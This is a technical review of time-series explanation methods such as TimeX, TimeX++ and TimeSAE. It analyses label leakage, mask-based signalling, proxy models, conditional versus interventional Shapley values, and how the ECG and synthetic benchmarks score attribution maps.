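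Copying the trace brings both L(label) and L(distribution) to zero, so only the reference term penalises it. In the ten-step trace, suppose the average reading is 0.3 at every step. If the mask keeps the abnormal beat, restoring the rest of the trace adds just 0.002 to the reference term, because the resting line is already close to average. Restoring the beat when the mask has dropped it adds (1.3² + 1.0² + 0.6²)/10, or about 0.31. Training can avoid that larger penalty by moving the mask to the beat, as an explainer should.

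The restraint is much weaker for faint evidence. Suppose f relies on the two readings of 0.4 on either side of the beat. The generator can restore both with a penalty of 0.002 and preserve f's prediction, even though the map highlights other readings. The mask could also leak information, because the generator might learn to infer the class from the mask's shape and then produce a typical trace for it. A direct test would be to hold the mask fixed, change only the discarded readings, and see whether the generated series and f's prediction change with them.

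The ablations, again scored by AUPRC, fit this reading.

| Version of TimeX++ | ECG | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.6599 | 0.8905 | 0.7589 |
| Without the distribution term | 0.6417 | 0.8303 | 0.7484 |
| Without label consistency | 0.6209 | 0.2251 | 0.0950 |
| Without the reference term | 0.1516 | 0.1943 | 0.0688 |

Without the reference term, the maps get much worse on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to having no reference explanation to generate from. Leakage would also explain it, because if copying carries no penalty, all masks work equally well and f's predictions can't guide the choice. On ECG, removing the term raised the average score of the truly important steps from 0.46 to 0.63 but lowered precision from 0.73 to 0.14, so high scores had evidently spread to many unimportant steps.

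The distribution term, which is meant to make the inputs recognisable to f, contributes the least. Removing it lowers the score by about 3 per cent on ECG, 7 per cent on FreqShapes and 1 per cent on SeqComb-MV, so most of the success of TimeX++ on these tests doesn't come from this term. The reference term may also help make the inputs recognisable, since average readings in the gaps are less disruptive than raw noise.

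### Masks learned without the model

The version without label consistency raises another doubt. In the pseudo-code for TimeX++, the original model f appears only in the label-consistency term. If the experiment followed the pseudo-code, removing that term left an explainer that never used the model it was explaining. On ECG it still scored 0.6209, 94 per cent of the full version's score and above the 0.47 that TimeX reached with its proxy.

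This is also an inference, and it holds only for ECG. On FreqShapes and SeqComb-MV the score dropped to 0.23 and 0.10, so the maps clearly depended on f there. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ECG score held up because the generated series stay in distribution without leaking the label, but that would also be true of the two synthetic datasets.

The reference term is a likelier explanation. Discarding a step adds at least σ² to the loss, because the generator can't predict the noise, whereas keeping it can add nothing. Without f, minimising the loss therefore favours masks that keep the steps whose readings vary most across the dataset. If the heartbeats sit at similar positions in the one-second recordings, those would be the steps around the QRS interval. Nobody has tested this, but scoring a map made only of the variance at each step would be an easy check.

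An explainer can find the QRS interval without learning anything about the classifier f. A high AUPRC on ECG is therefore weak evidence that TimeX++ has found what f relied on, even though TimeX++ uses f rather than a proxy.

### Changing the prediction

The counterfactuals that Zheng and colleagues added to TimeX++ in August 2026 show a cardiologist what would have had to be different for f to call the trace normal. The explainer picks a target class, learns a mask and a set of changes E, and adds the changes inside the mask:

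x̃ = x + m · E

During training, an extra term, ε, adds some variation from a real series of the target class. The label loss is now lower when f predicts the target class, and a further loss penalises changes outside the mask. Zheng and colleagues want to avoid adversarial noise, meaning tiny changes scattered over the whole series that flip the prediction without resembling any meaningful difference.

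The paper calls the penalty on changes outside the mask a "hard causal anchor", but the formula already prevents most of these changes. The product m · E is zero wherever the mask is zero, so outside the mask the penalty can act only on ε, which the explainer drops after training. Inside the mask, the penalty doesn't limit the size of the changes.

Across six datasets and all possible target classes, between 85 and 98.5 per cent of the counterfactuals reached their target, and the mask covered between 8 and 52 per cent of the readings. On ECG the explainer changed only 8 per cent of the readings. But the average squared change over the whole trace was 0.77, twice that of CoMTE, an older method that copies in segments from a real series of another class and that changed every reading. Per altered reading, the TimeX++ changes were about eleven times as large as CoMTE's. The resulting trace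 may not resemble any heartbeat f was trained on. The distance measurements don't show whether it does, because they cover only the series generated for attribution maps.

The counterfactuals withstood random noise. When Zheng and colleagues added it to half of the time steps on FreqShapes and LowVar, more than 80 per cent of the counterfactuals still received the target class.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that the counterfactuals give the attribution maps causal support, since changing the highlighted part changes the prediction. That would be a real advance over checking that the prediction stays the same. But the two modes train with different values of r and can produce different masks for the same trace. A successful counterfactual shows that f is sensitive to the readings in the counterfactual's mask. It doesn't confirm the map that the user sees or show that f relied on those readings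 for the original prediction.

### Rebuilding the input from concepts

TimeSAE (Oublal and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and rebuild data, instead of masks. The encoder, E, turns a trace into a list of numbers, c, most of them zero. Each number measures how strongly one learned pattern, or concept, is present. The decoder, g, rebuilds the trace from the active (nonzero) concepts, and f classifies the rebuilt trace. The list is longer than the trace, so the compression comes only from having few active concepts.

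To keep the list sparse, each concept has its own threshold, and strengths below it are set to 0. With thresholds of 0.5, strengths of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.3 would become 0, 0.9, 0 and 1.3. Keeping a fixed number of concepts instead often left some concepts permanently inactive. The concepts don't come with names, so users who want to link them to something familiar, such as a take-off in data on long jumpers, have to supply labelled examples after training.

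The loss has four parts. The autoencoder's own loss measures how well it rebuilds the trace and adds a penalty for each active concept:

L(SAE) = ‖x − g(E(x))‖² + η · (number of active concepts)

Label fidelity then checks the rebuilt trace on the original model:

L(fidelity) = ‖f(x) − f(g(E(x)))‖²

The consistency loss deals with new combinations. TimeSAE mixes concepts from different traces into a new list c′, decodes it and encodes the result again, which should give back the same list:

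L(consistency) = average of ‖E(g(c′)) − c′‖²

This trains the autoencoder, but not f, to handle unfamiliar combinations. The training data for f may not include any series that contains both patterns.

The counterfactual loss concerns interventions, in which TimeSAE changes one concept, decodes the new list and passes the series to f. It is a contrastive loss. If the same intervention is applied to two traces, f's outputs should be similar, and different interventions should give different outputs. The total is

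L = L(SAE) + L(fidelity) + α · L(consistency) + λ · L(counterfactual)

The encoder sees the whole trace, as the TimeX++ generator does. That isn't a leak here, because the method is meant to rebuild the trace and the explanation is the short list of concepts. However, the decoder could pack so much into each concept that a short list no longer explains much.

Oublal and colleagues removed TimeSAE's losses one at a time in tests on FreqShapes. Their faithfulness score is the squared change in f's output when TimeSAE switches off the concepts it marks as relevant.

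| Version of TimeSAE | AUPRC | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.741 | 2.12 |
| Without consistency | 0.695 | 1.61 |
| Without counterfactuals | 0.638 | 1.91 |
| Without label fidelity | 0.531 | 1.31 |

Label fidelity matters most on both measures, which supports checking the rebuilt series on the original model. The counterfactual loss, the part designed for faithfulness, has the smallest effect on the faithfulness score. The paper also reports the two scores in the top row, with the same margins of error, as the results for ETTh1, an energy dataset, so one of the two entries may be a mistake.

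### Does the order of effects survive?

Oublal and colleagues also prove that if one intervention truly has a larger effect than another, TimeSAE's estimates of the two effects will be in the same order, provided that the error is small enough. They call this property order-faithfulness. They define the true effect of an intervention as the average change in f's output when the concept really changes and everything else responds as it would in the world. TimeSAE can only estimate this effect, which it does by editing the list and decoding it.

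It assumes that f gives nearly the same output for each rebuilt trace as for the real one. It also assumes that, for each intervention, f's output on the decoded counterfactual differs from its output under the true intervention by at most ε on average.

The reasoning takes a few lines. Each estimated effect is f's output after the intervention minus its output for the rebuilt trace. The second part is the same for both interventions, so it cancels when the two effects are compared. What remains is an error of at most ε on each side, and the order is safe if

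true effect 1 − true effect 2 > 2ε

Suppose the true effects are 0.30 and 0.20. With ε = 0.04, the first estimate could be as low as 0.26 and the second as high as 0.24, so the ranking would still be correct. With ε = 0.06, the estimates could be 0.24 and 0.26, and the ranking would be wrong.

The result is correct but modest, because it protects the ranking of effects, not their size, and guarantees little for concepts with similar effects. The second assumption is the harder problem, because measuring ε requires knowing how a real heart trace would have looked if a single concept had been different, and no dataset contains that information. For a pattern that the autoencoder found by itself, it may not even be clear what a true intervention would be.

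The training loss encourages f to respond similarly to the same intervention on different traces, but it doesn't fill this gap because it contains no true counterfactual outputs to compare with. The decoder could produce the same unrealistic distortion every time a concept changes, and f could respond to it consistently. The counterfactual loss would then be low while ε stayed large.

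## Can a proxy agree with the original and still give the wrong reason?

Liu and colleagues, and later Oublal and colleagues, charged that consistent behaviour in TimeX's proxy need not mean a consistent explanation.

Liu and colleagues support the charge with an example of signalling, in which the mask itself reveals the answer. They also cite an experiment on three real datasets, where results varied less between runs for TimeX++ than for TimeX. They attribute this to TimeX++ avoiding the label leakage that comes from retraining a model. But a proxy could leak the same amount in every run, so low variation doesn't show that leakage is absent, and the example remains the main support for the charge.

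### Ten values and a code

In a smaller version of the example, every series has ten values, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The original model outputs 1 if the third value is positive and 0 otherwise, so the correct explanation is the third value.

An explainer could show only the first −1 in the series when the answer is 1, and only the first +1 when the answer is 0. If the series doesn't contain that value, the explainer would show only the first value in the series.

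| Series | Original's answer | Value shown | Proxy's answer | Original's answer with zeros in the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + − + + − − + − + + | 1 | −1 at step 2 | 1 | 0 |
| − − − + − + + − + − | 0 | +1 at step 4 | 0 | 0 |
| + + + + + + + + + + | 1 | +1 at step 1 | 0 | 0 |
| − − − − − − − − − − | 0 | −1 at step 1 | 1 | 0 |

The explainer picks a −1 when the third value is a +1 and the answer is 1, and a +1 when the third value is a −1 and the answer is 0. A proxy that trains on these masked series will therefore learn to answer 1 for a −1 and 0 for a +1. It is wrong only when all ten values are the same, which is true of 2 of the 1,024 possible series. Its fidelity is 1 − 1/512, or about 99.8 per cent, even though the explainer never shows the third value.

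The original model does much worse on the same masked series. With zeros in the gaps, the third value in the series is always zero, which is not positive, so the model always outputs 0 and is right half the time. Random +1s and −1s in the gaps also give 50 per cent. The original model is frozen, so it can't learn the code. This is the advantage of measuring label consistency on f, as TimeX++ does, provided that its generator doesn't restore the hidden values.

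The example proves that a proxy can agree with the original almost perfectly and still give a wrong explanation. It doesn't show why training would produce one, because showing the third value is just as short as the code and works for all 1,024 series. A penalty on long explanations favours the code when the real evidence is longer. Suppose the original answers 1 when at least two of the third, fifth and eighth values are positive. A correct explanation must then show at least two values, while the code still needs only one and still works 99.8 per cent of the time.

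### What the best proxy learns

The general point follows from a short calculation. Take one masked input and collect all the full series that produce it during training. The proxy can't tell them apart, so it has to return the same number, q, for all of them. Its average squared error over the group is

average of (f(X) − q)² = variance of f(X) + (average of f(X) − q)²

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero when q is the group's average. With M for the mask and X_M for the values it keeps, the best proxy therefore returns

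q(kept values, mask) = E[ f(X) | X_M = kept values, M = mask ]

where E[A | B] is the average of A over the cases in which B holds.

If the masks are random and independent of the input, the group is a fair sample of all series with those kept values. The second condition then adds no information, and the best proxy returns E[f(X) | kept values]. If the explainer chooses the mask after seeing the input, the group contains only the series for which it would choose that mask. The proxy then trains on a biased sample, and the choice of mask can reveal the original model's output.

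In the ten-value example, 512 series begin with −1. The third value is positive in half of them, so a proxy trained on random masks would return 0.5 given only that first −1. But the explainer shows this −1 only for the 256 series whose answer is 1 and for the series of ten −1s. The average answer over those 257 series is 256/257, or about 0.996. The shown value is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the explainer chose it.

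The result also holds for class probabilities under the Kullback–Leibler divergence. TimeX's optimum has no such simple formula because its losses compare pairs of traces. However, its proxy also trains on inputs that an explainer selected.

### Explainers that learned a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found such codes in practice when they studied L2X and INVASE. Both explainers train a selector to choose the mask and a predictor to classify the masked input. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0 per cent accuracy while showing its predictor only one of 784 pixels. The selector had classified the image and passed on the result through its choice of pixel, since no single pixel can distinguish ten digits.

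They also proved that this solution is optimal under the training objective. If the full input determines the class, there are at least as many individual inputs as classes, and the objective penalizes every extra input shown, then an optimal selector shows at most one. An image with 784 pixels, for example, has more than enough to assign a different pixel to each of the ten digits.

A subtler failure is an explanation that is mostly correct but omits an important input. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea at higher temperatures. Temperature matters every day, but the selector can hide it on warm days, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means a warm day. The predictions don't change and the explanation is one input shorter,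 so the training loss falls. This is essentially the paper's proof, and it applies to any "switch", the paper's term for an input that matters only through the range it falls in.

In their synthetic data, the eleventh input is a switch whose sign decides which of the others matter. Both signs are equally likely, so the proof implies that a code can hide the switch in half of the cases. INVASE identified it about 51 per cent of the time and L2X about 58 per cent. INVASE found between 83 and 90 per cent of all the important inputs on these datasets. It would have found at least 99.8 per cent if it had always included the switch, so hiding the switch accounts for nearly all of its misses.

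The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the code. INVASE can also identify the switch less than 50 per cent of the time. When Ellinson and colleagues made the inputs slightly correlated, it did so in only 6 per cent of cases, though this figure comes from one run per dataset.

These predictors learned from true labels, while TimeX's proxy learns to imitate a trained model. The mechanism is the same because in both cases a second network trains on masks that depend on the input.

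Concept-based explanations can leak too. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) covers models that first estimate human-readable concepts and then predict from them. During training, the concept scores often pick up extra information about the input because it improves the prediction, so a score labelled "irregular rhythm" may also contain something else. TimeSAE is less exposed to this leakage because f stays frozen and receives information from the concepts only through a rebuilt trace.

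### How much room does TimeX leave for a code?

Three parts of TimeX's design make signalling harder. The most effective is probably the penalty that pulls each mask score towards a fixed probability r, usually 0.5. Queen and colleagues include it to regularise the masks, but it also limits how much a mask can signal. If every score were exactly 0.5, the masks would be coin flips and contain no information about the trace. More generally,

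average KL( prediction from kept values and mask ‖ prediction from kept values alone ) ≤ I(mask; trace) ≤ average L(prior)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, I is mutual information, and both predictions are the best possible. The left side measures how much the choice of mask adds to an honest prediction. The first inequality holds because that amount can't exceed the total dependence between masks and traces. The second holds because mutual information is the average KL divergence of each trace's mask distribution from the overall mask distribution, and replacing the overall distribution with any other fixed one can only increase that average.

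In the ten-value example, each score of 0 or 1 adds a penalty of log 2, about 0.69. The code in the table always shows one value and hides the other nine, so its penalty is 6.9. The correct explanation gives the third value a score of 1 and leaves the others at 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69. Another code has the same penalty. It always keeps the tenth value when the answer is 1, drops it when the answer is 0, and leaves the rest at 0.5. If the original needs two or three values, this code has a lower penalty than the correct explanation. The smoothness penalty doesn't prevent this, since a single raised score has no more edges than a raised segment.

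The limit is loose on real data. The heart recordings have 360 steps and five classes. Naming one of five classes takes at most 2.3 bits, but a map that scores a tenth of the steps at 0.9 and the rest at 0.5 has a penalty of about 13, equivalent to 19 bits.

The copied weights help in a different way, because the proxy's encoder starts training with the same evidence as the original's. In the ten-value example, raising the third value's score would improve the proxy's output immediately, whereas a code works only after the proxy has learned it. Training therefore begins close to a solution in which the scores reflect the evidence the original uses. However, the loss doesn't keep the proxy's weights near the original's. The copy also inherits any missingness bias, the tendency to favour one class when parts of the input are missing. If blank stretches already push the encoder towards "normal",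 the generator can use them as a code for normal traces without the proxy having to learn it.

As a third protection, TimeX requires the proxy to reproduce the similarities between the original's embeddings as well as its classes. A code for the class isn't enough if the original also distinguishes between traces within a class. But if the original's embeddings form one tight cluster per class, as they may in a very confident classifier, the code would satisfy most of the similarity loss too.

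The charge is therefore right that TimeX's objective allows a code, but TimeX doesn't seem to rely mainly on one. Its AUPRC of 0.83 on FreqShapes would be hard to explain if its maps highlighted inputs outside the real patterns. That score is weaker evidence against a partial code like the one in the café example, where most of the map is correct but one important input is missing.

### Training the proxy on random masks

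The calculation above suggests fixing this by training the proxy on masks that don't depend on the input. *Have We Learned to Explain?*, by Jethani and colleagues, does this with an explainer called REAL-X. While the predictor trains, a coin flip decides whether to keep each part of the input. The selector then learns which masks let this predictor do well. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, it can't learn to decode an answer from the selector's choice of mask.

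EVAL-X, the same kind of predictor, checks other explainers. It trains on random masks and then classifies each input from only the parts that another explainer selects. In the digit experiment, Jethani and colleagues also tested BASE-X, a version of REAL-X that trains its selector and predictor together.

| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
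| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The last two rows are the most informative to compare because they differ mainly in whether the predictor trains on the selector's masks. Their accuracy with their own predictors is nearly the same, so measuring fidelity alone would not have revealed the code. ROAR, an older test that trains a new model on the masked inputs, would also have missed it because the new model can learn the code too.

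EVAL-X is less reliable for very short explanations. The coin-flip masks used in its training keep 392 of a digit's 784 pixels on average, and almost always between 350 and 434. The training data therefore included effectively no images with one visible pixel, so the 11.4 per cent comes from out-of-distribution inputs. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one pixel couldn't identify a digit under any fair test, but the exact figure means little. The problem is small with only eleven inputs. When Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible masks, the areas under the ROC curve for EVAL-X were at most 0.027 lower than for the separate models.

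*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a trained model. It trains a proxy on randomly masked inputs to match f's outputs on the full inputs, so the optimal proxy outputs E[f(X) | kept values]. This optimum is the same however the masks are sampled, as long as every mask can occur and the sampling doesn't depend on the input. In practice, *FastSHAP* favours masks that keep very few or nearly all of the inputs. With 784 inputs, about 7 per cent of the masks would keep exactly one, so the proxy's training would include inputs as short as short explanations.

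For heart traces, neither scheme is ideal, because explanations tend to be connected segments and scattered random masks rarely contain any. One fix would be to train a second proxy on traces paired with masks that TimeX made for other traces. The masks would then be realistic but contain no information about the traces they are paired with. If agreement with f fell sharply when TimeX's real pairs of traces and masks were run through this second proxy, that would show that the first proxy had been using a code in the masks.

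A random-mask proxy has a harder task than an ordinary one because it has to predict well for every possible mask, and the number of masks doubles with each additional input. Ellinson and colleagues list this as one of two drawbacks of REAL-X. The other is that the whole system can't be trained end to end with gradients. On their three datasets with a switch, REAL-X always selected the switch, but 4 to 15 per cent of the inputs it selected were irrelevant, compared with 3 or 4 per cent for their own method.

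The Hide&Seek method trains the selector and predictor together but replaces missing inputs with random draws from the data instead of zeros, so the predictor can't easily detect which inputs are missing. In the median run, Hide&Seek identified the switch in all cases, and it still did so more than 99.4 per cent of the time when every pair of inputs had a correlation of up to 0.9.

Ellinson and colleagues also argue that leakage would be impossible with a strict zero-or-one mask and replacements drawn to fit the kept values. The ten-value series is a counterexample. If fresh coin flips fill the nine gaps, a predictor that only checks whether the first value is −1 still agrees with the original about 75 per cent of the time, although the explainer never shows the third value. The explainer leaks information through its choice of which values to keep, even with no visible blanks. Showing the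 third value would give 100 per cent agreement, so training would favour that honest mask, but the replacements don't make leakage impossible.

TimeX similarly fills gaps with noise that has the right mean and variance at each step. This noise is likely to be easier to spot in a heart trace than in a table of separate measurements, because real heart readings change smoothly and the noise is jagged.

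### Two identical channels

Random masks solve the signalling problem but have a drawback, which is easiest to see with two electrode channels that always record the same value, either 0 or 1 with equal probability. In this example, f returns channel 1 and ignores channel 2.

A random-mask proxy given only channel 2 can still predict f perfectly. If channel 2 is 1, then so is channel 1, and E[f(X) | channel 2 = 1] = 1. Either channel alone is an equally short sufficient mask, so an explainer that searches for the shortest one may present channel 2 as the explanation.

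Other explainers use Shapley values to divide the credit between inputs. They reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average over all possible orders. The table shows this calculation for an input in which both channels are 1. In the last column, the original model gets the revealed channel and an independent random value for the hidden one.

| Channels kept | Random-mask proxy | Original, hidden channel drawn independently |
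|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Channel 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for channel 1** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Credit for channel 2** | 0.25 | 0 |

The proxy splits the credit equally between an input that f uses and one that f ignores. The ignored input can get credit even when the channels aren't identical. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example in which the second input matches the first with some probability. If they match 90 per cent of the time, the proxy's credits are 0.3 and 0.2, while the credits in the last column stay at 0.5 and 0.

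More training can't fix this, because the proxy's training data doesn't show which channel the original uses. A model that returned channel 2 would give the same outputs as f on every recording, so a proxy trained only on those recordings and outputs would be the same for both models.

Repairing the input has the same problem, even though it keeps the original model. If the explainer keeps channel 2 and fills in channel 1, the only plausible value for channel 1 is a copy of channel 2. The average of f over plausible fillings is E[f(X) | kept values], which is also what the ideal random-mask proxy returns. When both approaches work perfectly, they therefore compute the same quantity, and both give credit to the unused electrode. In practice their errors differ, because one depends on a well-trained proxy and the other on a good generative model.

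The duplication in the toy example is a practical problem for time series, because neighbouring readings are often nearly equal. A reading next to the one that f uses may get almost as much credit.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers who work on Shapley values have argued for years over the approaches in these two columns. They call the first conditional or observational, because it computes the expected value of f given the observed values of the kept inputs. They call the second marginal or interventional, because it sets some inputs and draws the others independently.

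*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gave the dispute its usual name. An explanation is true to the model if it shows which inputs change the model's output, and true to the data if it shows which inputs contain information about that output. The paper works through two applications with real data and concludes that neither approach is right in general. Jethani and colleagues make the same distinction in *FastSHAP* and acknowledge that their proxy reflects a model's dependence on the information in an input rather than its "algebraic" dependence.

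*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the opposing views. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum hold that the conditional approach confuses association with causation, and recommend the interventional approach for almost every use. They are clearly right about f in the electrode example, where unplugging electrode 2 would not change the output even though it had half the credit.

Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management. They object that the interventional approach tests the model on inputs that never occur, and can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated inputs, where many test points lie well outside the training data and the model has to extrapolate. The paper still recommends the interventional approach for explaining a model and the conditional one for studying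 relationships in the data.

The electrode example makes the interventional approach look safer than it is, because the function that returns channel 1 behaves sensibly even when the electrodes disagree. A neural network trained only on matching electrodes may give an arbitrary output when one channel shows a heartbeat and the other is flat, just as it may for a zero-filled trace. The method that best isolates what f uses therefore brings back the out-of-distribution problem that proxies and realistic fillings were meant to solve.

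The conditional answer is wrong for someone who wants to know which electrode the classifier depends on, however well the proxy is trained. The interventional answer can be right, but only if f behaves reasonably on recordings that no patient would produce. A doctor who wants to know which signals contain evidence for the diagnosis may prefer the conditional answer, because both electrodes contain it.

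*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation but restricts it to combinations that resemble real data. This should help when two inputs are only loosely related, because many realistic combinations remain in which one changes and the other doesn't. When the channels are identical, no such combinations exist, because a 1 in channel 2 is realistic only with a 1 in channel 1. The compromise therefore gives the unused electrode half the credit again.

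## Which choice does better when explanations are tested?

Researchers mostly test attribution maps for time series in one of two ways. They either hide a known signal in synthetic data and check whether the map highlights it, or remove readings from a series and check how the prediction changes. In both cases, they still have to decide whether the map should explain the original model or a proxy.

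### Planted signals

Queen and colleagues build FreqShapes by planting regular spikes in 50 steps of noise. The spikes point up or down and have one of two spacings, so there are four classes. The researchers train a classifier on these series, run the explainer and compare its map with the positions of the spikes. This test scores the map without using a model, but it assumes that the classifier used all of the planted signal.

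Queen and colleagues support this assumption by designing the data to rule out shortcuts and by checking that the classifier is accurate. On FreqShapes its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.97 out of 1. But an accurate classifier may need only part of the signal. Suppose a series has five spikes, ten steps apart, each one step long. Two neighbouring spikes give away both the direction and the spacing, so the classifier could ignore the other three. A map that ranks those two spikes first and all other steps equally would describe this classifier perfectly. Its precision would be 1 for the first two fifths of the signal and 5/50 for the rest, so its AUPRC would be

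0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

A map that marked all five spikes would score 1 and be wrong about the classifier.

Most papers also report the area under precision (AUP) and the area under recall (AUR), which average precision and recall over every cut-off between 0 and 1. Both depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. In the ten-step heart trace, the three steps of the beat score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives an AUR of 0.8. Halving every score would halve the AUR but leave the AUPRC unchanged. Since Queen and colleagues define attribution maps by their order alone, AUPRC is the fairer measure.

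The ECG data has no planted signal, so Queen and colleagues use software to locate the QRS interval and treat it as the right answer. They score only the traces with left or right bundle branch block, which cardiologists diagnose from that interval. Both conditions usually also change the T wave that follows. If a classifier also used the T wave, an accurate explanation would score lower for showing it.

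### Removing readings

Most real datasets have no known correct explanation, so researchers use occlusion tests. Queen and colleagues remove a growing share of the lowest-scoring readings and run f on what remains. They measure the AUROC, which for two classes is the chance that f ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If the map is good, the predictions should stay accurate until only the important readings are left. Other versions remove the highest-scoring readings first and expect the predictions to fail.

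This test uses f to evaluate the explanations, which is appropriate because they are explanations of f. But it gives f masked series, which Queen and colleagues avoided giving it during training because its response to them is unpredictable. On Boiler, a set of simulated sensor readings from heating boilers, TimeX preserved an AUROC 27.8 per cent higher on average than Dynamask's. Some of that difference may reflect how f responds to the values that replace the masked ones.

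Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the choice of replacement values can affect test results more than the choice of explainer. They replaced the 10 per cent of readings rated most important with either the average for that channel or zeros. The Epilepsy dataset contains one-second brain recordings in which f detects seizures. Lower test scores are better, because the replaced readings were supposed to be the important ones.

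| Explainer | AUROC on Epilepsy, averages | AUROC on Epilepsy, zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| Dynamask | 0.816 | 0.361 |
| TimeX | 0.852 | 0.454 |
| TimeX++ | 0.845 | 0.355 |

For the three real explainers, switching the filler from averages to zeros lowers the AUROC by 0.40 to 0.49. Explainers with the same filler differ by at most 0.10. Dynamask is best with averages, and TimeX++ is narrowly best with zeros.

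The scores below 0.5 are odd too. A classifier that has only lost its evidence should move towards guessing, but f tended to rate recordings with seizures as less likely to contain one. Perhaps the remaining readings or the zeros pointed to the wrong class. Zeros in random places did no harm, so the cause seems to be a combination of the filler's value and its position, which an occlusion test can't separate.

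The full results also contain repeated entries. TimeX scores 0.4646 ± 0.0574 on two datasets, and Dynamask's zero-filled score on Epilepsy is identical, including the margin, to TimeX++'s score on Boiler. Some of these are probably copying errors, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

### Retraining the judge

In an older test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), researchers remove the highest-scoring readings from every series in both the training and test data, then train a new classifier on what is left. Because the new classifier is trained on masked series, they aren't out-of-distribution for it. If its accuracy falls sharply, the removed readings contained information that the rest did not.

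The objection is that ROAR tests a new classifier instead of f. In the example of the two identical electrode channels, f returns channel 1 and ignores channel 2, so a correct map gives all the credit to channel 1. When channel 1 is removed, the new classifier learns to read channel 2 and is still right every time, so the correct map fails the test. ROAR measures whether the information survives elsewhere in the data, not whether f used it. A retrained classifier can also learn from signalling. ROAR makes the same trade-off as TimeX, since both train another model so that masked series become familiar.

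### TimeX against TimeX++

The papers that introduced TimeX and TimeX++ share five datasets for which the correct explanation is known. The table gives the AUPRC of both methods on each dataset, with integrated gradients for comparison. f is a transformer on all five.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.7516 | 0.8324 | 0.8905 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.5760 | 0.7124 | 0.8468 |
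| SeqComb-MV | 0.3298 | 0.6878 | 0.7589 |
| LowVar | 0.8691 | 0.8673 | about 0.95 |
| ECG | 0.4182 | 0.4721 | 0.6599 |

The LowVar figure for TimeX++ is calculated from the 8.91 per cent improvement over the strongest competitor that Liu and colleagues report. TimeX++ does better than its competitors on every dataset, and by a wide margin on SeqComb-UV and ECG.

The choice of model does not seem to decide the outcome, since integrated gradients also keeps the original model and TimeX clearly beats it on four of the five datasets. The two methods are level on the fifth, LowVar, where the signal is an unusually quiet stretch in one of two channels.

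The comparison between TimeX and TimeX++ is also weak because the two methods seem to have explained different trained models. The scores that Liu and colleagues give for TimeX and the other competitors match those of Queen and colleagues to four decimals, including the margins of error, although the margins are labelled standard errors in one paper and standard deviations in the other. A new run would be unlikely to reproduce every digit, so Liu and colleagues probably copied the figures. Yet the F1 score of the classifier f on FreqShapes is 0.972 in the earlier paper and 0.992 in the later one, and on ECG it is 0.915 in the earlier paper and 0.907 in the later one.

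This could matter, because explanation scores depend heavily on the model being explained. In tests by Queen and colleagues, integrated gradients scored 0.75 on FreqShapes when explaining a transformer, 0.93 with an LSTM (a network that reads a series step by step and keeps a memory of it) and 0.996 with a convolutional network (which slides small filters along the series). Scores for two transformers with the same design should differ much less. I expect most of the gap on SeqComb-UV to remain in a fair rerun, though nobody has published one.

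The ECG gap is less informative. Label consistency is the only part of the TimeX++ loss that uses f, and TimeX++ covers about four fifths of the gap without it.

### Different figures for the same explainer

Both papers repeat some of the tests with an LSTM or a convolutional network (CNN) as the original model. This time their figures for TimeX don't always agree.

| Original model and dataset | TimeX, 2023 paper | TimeX, 2024 paper | TimeX++ |
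|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, FreqShapes | 0.9974 | 0.9903 | 0.9939 |
| LSTM, SeqComb-MV | 0.1298 | 0.1298 | 0.4052 |
| LSTM, ECG | 0.6057 | 0.6057 | 0.6512 |
| CNN, FreqShapes | 0.9941 | 0.7489 | 0.9134 |
| CNN, SeqComb-MV | 0.7016 | 0.7016 | 0.7822 |
| CNN, ECG | 0.7844 | 0.6401 | 0.6726 |

TimeX++ beats TimeX in all six comparisons with the 2024 figures, but in only three with the 2023 figures, which put TimeX well ahead on two of the three CNN tests. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have rerun TimeX on newly trained networks in some cases and copied the earlier score in others, which would fit the mix of matching and differing entries.

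The SeqComb-MV result with an LSTM is the clearest point in favour of TimeX++, which reached 0.41. That score is poor but better than any other explainer's on that test. Queen and colleagues report that TimeX did not converge there, meaning that its training never settled on a useful solution. Explaining through a proxy carries this risk because the proxy is another network that has to be trained.

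Liu and colleagues also compared TimeX and TimeX++ on flood warnings in Florida. The classifier, f, takes a week of hourly water levels, gate and pump settings and rainfall, and predicts whether the water at one station will reach warning height. f had a higher F1 score on TimeX++'s versions of the series than on TimeX's. The design of this test favours TimeX++, because TimeX++ trains its generated series on f, whereas TimeX prepares masked series only for its proxy.

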